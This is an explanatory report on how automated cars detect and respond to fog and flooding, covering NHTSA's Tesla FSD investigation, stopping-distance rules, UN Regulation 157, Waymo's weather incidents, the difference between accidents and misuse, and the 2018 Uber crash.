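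### The investigation of Tesla

The most detailed public evidence about degradation detection in cars on sale comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* places the crash in Rimrock, Arizona. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report such crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA does not say that the report prompted the update.

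NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. It covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles and four crashes, including the one in Arizona. The other three happened between March and May 2024 and all involved the Model 3, according to Engadget's *Tesla's FSD is under federal investigation after four reduced-visibility crashes*. One of them reportedly caused an injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes. It still listed one death and one injury in total, but it now counted two crashes as injury incidents instead of one and did not explain the discrepancy. The number of vehicles covered rose to 3,203,754, partly because the case now included the 2025 and 2026 model years. That number is NHTSA's estimate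 of how many cars have FSD, not how many have shown a fault.

Not all nine crashes happened in fog. NHTSA attributes the poor visibility in the first four to conditions "such as sun glare, fog, or airborne dust", but neither there nor in later documents does it specify which condition applied to which crash. The July 2026 letter calls fog, glare and airborne dust "known crash scenarios", so at least one of the nine presumably happened in fog. NHTSA's public documents do not show how many did, or what reduced visibility in the fatal crash.

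The investigation also narrowed. In 2024, NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure to detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026, it described a failure of the degradation detection system to detect that FSD was degraded and to warn the driver. In the later description, NHTSA accepts that cameras will sometimes be unable to see and focuses on whether the system recognises this and the driver finds out in time.

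### What the regulator found

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common road conditions that were impairing its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. An alert that late is of little use, because a driver who is travelling at 30 metres a second and takes one and a half seconds to react covers 45 metres before touching the brake.

Tesla's own analysis of the update suggests how hard the problem is. The company told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been on the cars at the time. It might not have prevented even those three, since an earlier warning might only have reduced the speed of the impact.

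NHTSA says that the available data raise concerns about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated", which is weaker than a finding that the updated system is defective. In the same document, it says it doesn't know when Tesla released the update or which cars have it. It planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related and are not among the nine.

The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD active, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA says in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate inquiry, that Tesla submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

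The investigation is better evidence of how the detection system failed than of how often it failed. Nine crashes among more than three million cars are not enough to calculate a risk without the distance that drivers covered with FSD in poor visibility, which NHTSA has not published. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by model and driving mode but not by weather, so even a complete answer to that request would not provide a crash rate in fog.

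### What the regulator is still asking

Several of the 24 requests in the July letter concern the threshold problem. For both versions of the Vision Failsafe, NHTSA asks for the classification threshold, the reason for any adjustment to it, and the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. With these counts, NHTSA could calculate D and F for Tesla's test data. To estimate how many alarms are false on the road, it would also need to know how often drivers meet fog, glare and dust.

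NHTSA also asks Tesla about changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. It asks Tesla to describe any trade-offs, including changes in the number of real hazards that the system missed. The request shows that the regulator considers it possible that Tesla accepted more missed hazards in return for smoother driving, but it doesn't establish that Tesla did so.

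NHTSA states in its letter that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks Tesla why it made these changes and whether it tested their effect on safety and on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as evidence that drivers were ignoring a red alert that appeared too often. Without Tesla's answer, it is impossible to tell whether the changes made the warning more or less effective.

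The regulator also asks for a timeline of each detection: how long the system takes to recognise a visibility problem once the problem comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. It also asks whether there are conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for messages, technical documents and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla gave the agency during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document "particularly relevant" to changes in the detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limitations of cameras alone. Its contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* argues that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but Fred Lambert, who wrote the article,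 had not seen the document and based this on its title. The title doesn't show whether the document is a test report, a proposal or something else.

NHTSA also lists 15 public claims about FSD and asks Tesla whether each one is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla posted on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such claims has less reason to watch for fog and may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the car can see.

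NHTSA had raised a similar concern at the start of the case, writing in its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that drivers might not know they were responsible for deciding whether conditions were suitable for FSD. A driver can hardly make that decision without knowing how much the cameras can see.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla has said little publicly about the investigation. It did not respond to Axios (2024) when the case opened, and it did not immediately respond to Bloomberg News when NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, according to Transport Topics. Its technical answers to the regulator are largely confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its December 2024 response secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use the material to improve their own vehicles and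 that "nefarious actors" could use it to damage the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version.

The company maintains that FSD (Supervised) requires an attentive driver, and it states in a footnote on its website that active supervision is necessary. By that reasoning, a driver who can see the fog should already be slowing down, whether or not the car gives a warning. NHTSA is concerned that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired.

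Tesla also says that its cameras have improved. On an April 2025 earnings call, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, the test results and a list of the cars that have it. Even if the capability works for glare, it would not solve the problem of fog, because measuring the arriving light better cannot recover light that the droplets have scattered away. Musk has publicly defended removing radar, but Lambert reports that Musk told him privately that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, and that no such radar existed at the time.

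Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and false braking. NHTSA moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Answers about the yellow alert and the detector's error counts were still due on 12 August.

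The extension memo, dated 6 August, is the latest known document in the case. There is no known recall, closing decision or public version of Tesla's answers to the July letter. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson described three more fatal crashes in which Tesla reported that one of its driver-assistance systems was active, and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Those crashes do not belong with the nine unless evidence emerges that poor visibility contributed to them.

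## What the vehicle does when visibility falls

Once a car has detected fog, it can slow down, hand control to a driver or stop. A fleet operator can also keep its cars parked. How much a car needs to slow down depends mainly on how far ahead it can detect an obstacle.

### The stopping-distance rule

To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, a car must be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects one. Stopping has two parts. During a short delay, t, the software recognises the obstacle and the brakes build up pressure, while the car continues at its original speed, v, and covers a distance of vt. The car then slows down at a constant rate, a, and covers another v²/(2a). If R is the reliable detection range, the rule is:

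vt + v²/(2a) ≤ R

Solving for the highest speed that satisfies the rule gives:

v = a(√(t² + 2R/a) − t)

Suppose the car's sensors have a range of 50 metres, and it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which a wet road usually allows, after a delay of 0.5 seconds. Its highest safe speed is then 20 metres a second, or 72 km/h, because it travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking. A human driver who can see equally far but takes 1.5 seconds to react must keep to about 58 km/h.

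| Reliable detection range | Highest speed, 0.5 s delay | Highest speed, 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 28 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 25 m | 49 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 50 m | 72 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 100 m | 105 km/h | 90 km/h |

A car that can just stop within its 50-metre range at 72 km/h hits the obstacle at 22 km/h if it travels at 75 km/h instead. The impact is that fast even though the car needed only about 4 more metres to stop, because a braking car loses more speed with each metre as it slows.

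The opening example assumed harder braking, at 7.5 metres per second squared, and no delay, so the car could stop from 108 km/h in 60 metres. With a half-second delay, the same car would hit the van at 54 km/h.

R is the hardest quantity to know because it has to hold for the least visible object the car might meet. In the Seoul tests described earlier, software first detected a stationary car in heavy fog at distances from 27 to 47 metres. Detection at 47 metres would allow a speed of about 70 km/h, but detection at 27 metres would allow only 51. A car that set its speed by the average distance would be going too fast whenever it detected the obstacle later than that. A pedestrian in dark clothes might be harder to detect than any car.

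The rule also assumes that the obstacle is standing still. On a narrow road, an oncoming car also closes the gap, so each car has to stop within half the distance. A detection range of 50 metres then allows a speed of 49 km/h instead of 72.

If a car enters a sharp-edged fog bank at 108 km/h and its range drops to 50 metres, it has to slow from 30 to 20 metres per second. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes five seconds and 125 metres, and the car is breaking the rule the whole way. Harder braking shortens that distance but gives the traffic behind less warning. To obey the rule throughout, the car has to slow before it reaches the bank.

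### Weather limits in permits and regulations

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. California's definition covers the area, type of road, speed range, weather and time of day. To get a permit to put automated vehicles into public service, a manufacturer must identify this domain to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

California's permits describe fog in words instead of metres. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists their terms as of early 2025. Mercedes-Benz's motorway system, limited to 40 mph (64 km/h) in daytime, excluded "heavy fog", heavy dust and flooded highways. The delivery company Nuro could operate in "light to moderate fog". The robotaxi company Zoox had permission for "light rain and fog", but it is unclear whether "light" also applies to the fog. None of these entries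 gives a visibility distance, so the company has to decide where moderate fog ends and heavy fog begins.

Waymo's limits are much wider. Its first permit for driverless testing, in 2018, allowed fog and light rain, according to Insurance Journal (2018). By August 2026, Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covered "all rain, fog, and other conditions" and ruled out driverless operation only when snow or ice had accumulated widely on the road. In November 2026 the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways for reasons unrelated to fog. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) describes one car that drove into a construction zone and another that tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic.

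Although Waymo's permit covers all fog, its cars may not drive in all of it, because the company also sets narrower operating limits, which it can change by area, time of day or weather. A car outside these limits is supposed to bring itself to a safe state. The public can read the permit but not the limits. According to *California lawmakers open the gate for autonomous trucks in the state* (Hernández Dalas, 2026), a repost from the trade site The Robot Report, the rules that California's DMV adopted in April 2026 also include the power to impose weather restrictions on individual manufacturers.

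The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) comes closer to the stopping-distance rule. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the person in the driver's seat stays available to take over. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, and sets a minimum forward detection range for each maximum speed that a manufacturer declares:

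| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m |

The regulation bases these distances on braking at 5 metres per second squared. At 80 km/h and above, they match the formula with a delay of about half a second. At 60 km/h, the required range is 10 metres longer than the formula gives.

These ranges apply in good conditions. When the actual range is shorter or the road is slippery, the system must lower its maximum speed so that it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle. It must also detect conditions that reduce its range and compensate for them. The regulation gives examples, such as not switching on, handing control back to the driver or slowing down, but it sets no visibility at which the system has to stop driving. The manufacturer describes its strategy, and an independent technical service assesses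 it. These rules are stricter than a permit that only names fog, but they work only if the car can measure its detection range in fog.

A separate regulation, which the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted on 24 June 2026, covers cars that need no driver. It is based mainly on the manufacturer's own demonstration that the system is safe, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

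### Slowing down

Waymo says its cars tend to drive more slowly as fog thickens, which also helps them respond to traffic that has slowed for the same reason. But a slower car is an obstacle to the drivers who do not slow down in fog.

Suppose a driver travelling at 108 km/h first sees a car 60 metres ahead, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the car ahead is doing 72 km/h, the driver needs a gap of 25 metres to avoid hitting it. If it is doing 49 km/h, the driver needs 52 metres, so 60 is only just enough. If it has stopped, the driver needs 135 metres, and so hits it at almost 100 km/h.

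Driving slowly in fog reduces the risk of hitting something ahead but increases the risk of being hit from behind. The car behind can usually adjust to a moderate difference in speed, but it may be unable to avoid a stationary car.

### Handing over to a driver

Under UN Regulation No. 157, bad weather is an "unplanned event", and the system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects it. The request includes a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and must become more urgent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system brings the car to a stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. Fog in front of working sensors would not normally count as one.

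At 108 km/h, a car covers 300 metres in those ten seconds. The system must keep driving and may slow down, but normally may not stop. The stopping-distance rule still applies, so a car that detects fog should slow down and call the driver at the same time.

Ten seconds may also be too short for the driver. Someone who has been reading has to look up, find the road in the fog and work out where the other traffic is, and the 1.5-second reaction time in the table applies only to a driver who is already watching. The handover also lowers the safe speed. With a range of 50 metres, the system can safely drive at 72 km/h, but a human who takes over at that speed is driving 14 km/h too fast. A cautiously designed system would slow to 58 km/h, the safe speed for a human, before giving up control.

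Driver assistance guarantees no such period, and in some of the Tesla crashes the warning came only just before impact.

### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

A robotaxi has no driver to take over when it can't continue, so it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that usually means a stop in a safe place. The risk is the lowest available at the time, but it may still be high. Under UN Regulation No. 157, lane-keeping systems must stop in the place that reduces risk most under the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder. If the system can't reach a better place, it stops in its own lane.

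A car that stops in its lane in fog poses the same danger as the van in the opening example. The regulation requires it to switch on its hazard lights, which help. But even the bright rear lamp in the earlier calculation was visible only to about 87 metres, and the driver at 108 km/h needs 135.

Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, if it can find somewhere to stop. It has to detect the edge of the road and check that the shoulder is empty, using the same sensors whose failure made it pull over. The regulation allows lane-keeping systems to exceed 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during this manoeuvre. A city street lined with parked cars may have no free space.

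### Robotaxis in San Francisco fog

Shortly before 6 a.m. on 11 April 2023, five Waymo cars stopped in dense fog on San Aleso Avenue, a residential street in San Francisco. Waymo told Jalopnik that the cars had "determined they should pull over temporarily" (*Waymo Cars Don't Work In Heavy Fog*, 2023). The cars moved off as the fog began to clear. Waymo planned software updates in response to the incident, according to Reuters (*Waymo vehicles pull over in California due to fog*, 2023).

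Other accounts describe the stop less favourably. According to InsideEVs' *Five Waymo Robotaxis Blocked SF Traffic Because Of Heavy Fog*, four of the cars stopped in a traffic lane and the fifth straddled the centre of the road. Autobody News' *Self-Driving Fleet Causes Traffic Disruption on Foggy Morning in SF* reports that other drivers had to steer around the cars in the fog, and that one resident flashed his headlights at them before getting out to investigate.

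The cars recognised that they could not see well enough, which FSD apparently failed to do in several of the crashes NHTSA is investigating. They then had trouble finding a safe place to wait. On a quiet street at dawn this was mostly a nuisance, but five cars stopped in fog on a motorway could have caused a pile-up.

No comparable fog case appears to have made the news since, although a short stall on a quiet street could easily go unreported. Waymo's cars may have become better at driving in fog, or the company may have kept them out of the densest fog. The lack of reports isn't enough to tell which is true without figures for how far the cars have driven in dense fog.

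Cars that run the same software also tend to stop for the same reason at the same time. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed this on a larger scale. Waymo's cars treated each dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which is normal practice, but clusters of them stood motionless at the same junctions (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). The company had more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area. It paused the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, according to Fortune (2025). A fallback that is safe for one car can block traffic across a city when hundreds of cars use it at once, and a wide fog bank could have the same effect.

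### Waymo's flooding cases in 2026

Floods have caused Waymo more trouble than fog, and for a different reason. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the current swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

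The recall report cites a software problem that "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads. The slowing suggests that the car had detected something unusual ahead. Unlike an obstacle hidden by fog, the water is visible, but its depth is not. A camera records much the same shiny surface whether the water is five centimetres deep or fifty, so the software has to judge the depth from clues such as the shape of the road and what other vehicles are doing. The stopping-distance rule does not prevent this failure, because the car could stop in time but continues.

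Waymo responded by tightening its weather restrictions while it worked on better software. On 20 May, a storm in Atlanta exposed the limits of those measures. Rachael Knudsen, a journalist, was riding in a Waymo that got stuck in water three times, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) tells what happened:

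1. The car tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out remotely.
2. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself.
3. Under a bridge, it chose the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, although other cars were getting through more easily on the left. An agent reversed it out again.

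The first of these stops shows how a fallback can create a new hazard. Pulling over is sensible if the danger is on the road, but a car that can't recognise deep water can't tell whether its stopping place is any safer. At the bridge, a human driver would probably have taken a cue from the traffic in the left lane.

Waymo said that the flooding began before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory. It also said that only one of its cars in Atlanta needed recovery and that a "handful" of others were briefly held up. By 25 May, it had suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin because of floods or forecasts of more heavy rain.

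The same problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and had already reduced its fleet, but cars still became stuck. One blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets, and another sat disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. At around 11 a.m., Waymo announced in its app that it was pausing service, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Service resumed the next morning.

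Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) describes the cars that blocked junctions as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If the software kept them out of the water, Waymo may have replaced the error of driving into a flood and floating away with the error of stopping where the car could block an ambulance. The reports don't establish which explanation applies to which car.

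### Suspending the service

Waymo began its next pause before the weather arrived, stopping its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November after several days of talks with the city about forecast storms and unusually high tides. On 1 December it parked its Los Angeles robotaxis during another storm. Human-driven services also cut back that day, and the delivery company DoorDash suspended work in parts of the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026).

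Suspending service keeps cars from driving into water, stalling at junctions or stopping in traffic lanes, even if their software still has errors. It also leaves the roads clearer for emergency crews, which was one of Waymo's stated reasons for the November pause. A city may cope with one stranded robotaxi but not with dozens during a flood, and suspension is the only fallback that deals with hundreds of identical cars failing together.

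How well a pause in service works depends largely on its timing. On 18 November the pause came after cars had already become stuck, so it limited the disruption but did not prevent it. Pausing service when bad weather is forecast avoids this but causes some unnecessary closures. In the week of 23 November, later forecasts predicted less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, as World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reports, although the tides still threatened to flood low-lying roads.

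The pause also fell in Thanksgiving week, when many people travel. If people stay at home, as the city was asking them to, the pause causes little inconvenience and removes some risk. If they drive themselves or hail another car, they are still on the road in the same weather, with a human driving. When Knudsen gave up on her Waymo in Atlanta, an Uber with a human driver collected her about 20 minutes later. A robotaxi company that parks its cars therefore improves its own crash record even if its former passengers are no safer. Some people also need a ride to reach safety, and during the Los Angeles storm Uber offered free rides of up to $40 to and from designated shelters.

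Forecasts are also much less useful for fog than for large storms. Forecasters can track a storm for days, but fog can form in one valley within an hour or so while the next stays clear. The 2023 fog covered the southwestern part of San Francisco. Suppose a forecast warns of fog somewhere in a city with ten districts, and the company parks its whole fleet for nine hours. If dense fog covers one district for two hours, the company has given up 90 district-hours of service to avoid two district-hours of fog. If it ignores such forecasts, its cars will sometimes drive into fog without warning.

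Closing only the affected area suits fog better. Waymo reserves the right to change its service area at any time, and a car that detects dense fog could report it so that the company can divert the others. The first car would still need to be able to slow down and find a safe place to stop on its own.

Private cars have no fleet operator to keep them parked in fog. An automated system can be designed not to switch on in fog, as UN Regulation No. 157 allows, but the owner can still drive manually, with a longer reaction time than the system's.

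## How a weather failure differs from deliberate misuse

When a self-driving car hits a stopped van in fog, nobody intended the crash, whereas someone who drives a car into a crowd means to hurt people. The injuries may be equally severe, but preventing them takes different measures because an attacker, unlike fog, can respond to a precaution.

### Accidents, misuse and structural causes

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. They count unethical uses of AI in general as misuse, with malicious uses as the clearest cases. Their typical example of an accident is a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its environment. This can happen in fog, when the car's software misses a van ahead and treats the lane as empty.

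Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that dividing risks into misuse and accidents draws attention to the last step before the harm. People who study misuse ask how to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and people who study accidents ask how to make engineers more careful or more competent. People who take a structural perspective ask instead about the incentives and competition that surround the malicious person or the engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to asking why a slope became so steep instead of what set off the avalanche. For example, if robotaxi companies win customers by driving in fog that stops their rivals, replacing one careless engineer may not reduce the risk much.

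An accident can also have structural causes, so *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate category. According to the post, we can sensibly ask how much incentives contributed to a particular crash, but not what percentage of crashes are structural.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two correspond closely to misuse and accidents. Systemic risks arise when widespread use of AI changes society, for example by reducing demand for some kinds of work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural causes are broader because they also include the opposite effect, in which existing competition makes AI less safe. The report discusses the pressure to put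 speed before safety as an obstacle to managing risk, so a crash by a robotaxi that a company had rushed into service would probably count as a malfunction.

Their report covers only general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, so it doesn't cover a system built only to drive. They also define "malfunction" differently from car engineers, as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which would include missing the van. Car engineers usually reserve the word for a fault in the electronics or software, and a camera in fog may have no such fault.

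### The fog crash and three other cases

In Nice in 2016, a man drove a rented lorry into a crowd and killed 86 people. The lorry worked as he intended. Using an automated car in the same way would be misuse, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines by the intent to cause harm. Better sensors would not remove the danger, because the attacker wants the car to hit the people it detects.

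In an attack on the sensors, the attacker corrupts the data the car receives. The car behaves in a way its developer never intended, as it does in fog, but the attacker intends the harm. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated three kinds of interference with camera images and left the other sensors untouched. They tested two end-to-end driving systems on a 1,130-metre route and scored each on how much of the route it completed, with deductions for collisions and traffic offences. In the worst case, the score fell by 99%. Interfering with only some of the images was enough to cause severe failures. These results come from a simulator, so they don't show how easily anyone could do the same to a car on a real road.

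A driver who looks at a phone while using driver assistance as the car enters fog is using the system wrongly but does not want to hurt anyone. Safety engineers call this foreseeable misuse, meaning careless or mistaken use that a designer should expect. Anderljung and Hazell exclude accidents and incompetent use from their definition of misuse, so what a car engineer calls misuse may be an accident to someone who works on AI policy.

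| Case | Who intends harm? | Can the threat adapt to a fix? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in fog | nobody | no | better design, weather limits, recall, liability |
| Car as a weapon | the person directing the car | yes | access limits, street barriers, criminal law |
| Attack on sensors | the attacker | yes | security engineering, attack detection, criminal law |
| Driver who stops watching | nobody | only through changing habits | driver monitoring, clear warnings, traffic law |

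### What intent changes

Engineers can estimate how often cars will drive in fog. If a city has had dense fog on about 20 mornings a year for three decades, next year will probably be similar. Engineers can then multiply the expected number of trips in fog by the chance of a crash on each trip to get a rough forecast of crashes. That chance may be hard to measure, but a car's poor performance in fog does not make fog more common.

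The number of past attacks is a much weaker guide to future attacks. Ten years without an attack on a car's sensors may mean that attacks are difficult, or only that nobody has had a reason to try. If someone publishes a working technique, attacks could become common within weeks.

An adversary can also look for the weakness most likely to cause a crash. Suppose a fleet has two weaknesses:

- In thick fog, the software sometimes misses a dark van. The fleet meets this situation 10,000 times a year, and one encounter in 1,000 ends in a crash, which makes 10 crashes a year.
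- A very unusual pattern of light makes the software mistake an obstacle for clear road. It occurs naturally once in ten years and causes a crash half the time, which makes 0.05 crashes a year.

Fixing the fog problem would remove more than 99% of the expected crashes, so engineers concerned only with accidents should start there. An attacker who could recreate the light pattern 20 times a year would cause about 10 crashes, whether or not the engineers had fixed the fog problem. If the engineers then fixed the light problem too, the attacker could look for another weakness.

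A large fleet will encounter many of its weaknesses in fog by chance, even though nobody is searching for them. A combination of conditions that occurs once in 100 million kilometres will arise about once a month in a fleet that drives that far each month. A fix can also reduce the risk from fog by less than engineers expect, because a company with a better fog detector may allow its cars into thicker fog, and drivers who trust the detector may watch the road less carefully.

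Intent also weakens the argument for backup sensors. In the earlier example, an optical sensor missed 5% of objects in fog and a radar missed 1% in any weather. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same object about once in 2,000 times. But an attacker who knows that the car relies on radar when its optical sensor fails has a reason to interfere with both at once. The misses would then share a cause, so multiplying the two rates would no longer give a useful estimate. The radar still helps, because attacking two kinds of sensor should take more skill and equipment than attacking one, but how much it helps depends on how difficult the combined attack is and how determined the attacker is.

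### Different remedies

Preventing a crash in fog means changing the car or the conditions in which it drives. A recall can do this for a whole fleet, as with Waymo's recall after the San Antonio flood. Liability gives the manufacturer a reason to act before anyone is hurt. In many countries, an injured person can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer meant harm.

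Deliberate misuse can be countered at several stages, using measures that have no effect on fog. Anderljung and Hazell trace misuse from the capabilities a person needs, through the way those capabilities cause harm, to the response afterwards. Their detailed examples are toxic chemicals, harmful images and fraudulent emails, but the same stages apply to a car. A company can check who is hiring or controlling its vehicles, a city can put barriers around a crowded street, and the courts can imprison attackers, which prevents them from trying again and may deter some others.

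Access limits can obstruct far more legitimate use than misuse, as Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge. Suppose one robotaxi customer in a million plans an attack, and an identity check catches every attacker but wrongly rejects one honest customer in 1,000. The company would turn away about 1,000 honest customers for each attacker. Weather limits also prevent legitimate trips, by keeping cars parked on some mornings when they could have driven safely, but they do not require the company to decide which customers are dangerous.

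The remedies for accidents and deliberate misuse overlap in places. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two security researchers showed they could take control of a Jeep remotely. The company had to correct the weakness even though the researchers meant no harm. Criminal law can also apply to carelessness, such as when a driver stops watching the road.

### How vehicle standards divide the work

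ISO 21448, the standard for hazards in systems that work as designed, covers cases such as fog hiding a van. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, because a manufacturer can predict that some drivers will trust driver assistance too much. Designers therefore have to consider that a driver may overlook a warning or misunderstand who must watch the road. NHTSA's questions to Tesla about its yellow alert concern much the same problem.

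The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which are covered by ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021 by ISO and the engineering organisation SAE International. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers identify what an attacker could damage or control, trace the possible routes of attack, and rate the harm and feasibility of each attack. They can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the vehicle an attacker would need, and by how much opportunity the attacker would have. This suits a threat whose future frequency is hard to predict from its past frequency. For fog, engineers can instead ask how often the car will encounter it and what will happen when it does.

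Some deliberate acts fit neither standard well. ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which engineers call feature abuse. To avoid reminders to watch the road, an owner might trick the system that monitors the driver's attention, without intending harm or breaking into any software. Someone who uses a car's ordinary controls to drive into a crowd has not exploited a security flaw either. These standards divide up engineering work and do not determine who is to blame for a crash.

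### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, so weather does not explain the crash. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away, according to the 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) and could have stopped in about 30 metres by braking as hard as Uber's software allowed. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never classified her as a pedestrian. After each change, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her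 path.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

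Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 64 centimetres to clear the car. At an ordinary walking pace, that takes about half a second.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to argue for the structural perspective. In their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned it off because they feared an overly sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

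Zwetsloot and Dafoe published this account in February 2019, before NTSB's final report. The preliminary findings had established that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, as Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) reported. The final report adds the one-second delay and gives a different motive for it. Uber told NTSB it was concerned that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. The two motives are compatible, because needless braking is dangerous and also makes a poor impression. But the final report also shows a serious perception failure, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe play down.

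The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This supports the ordinary accident perspective, since a change in one person's behaviour might have saved Herzberg. But the NTSB also called such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked whether they were paying attention, so the same crash could have happened with another operator. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. According to Macrae, Uber had chosen Arizona partly for its limited regulation, after California revoked the company's licences.

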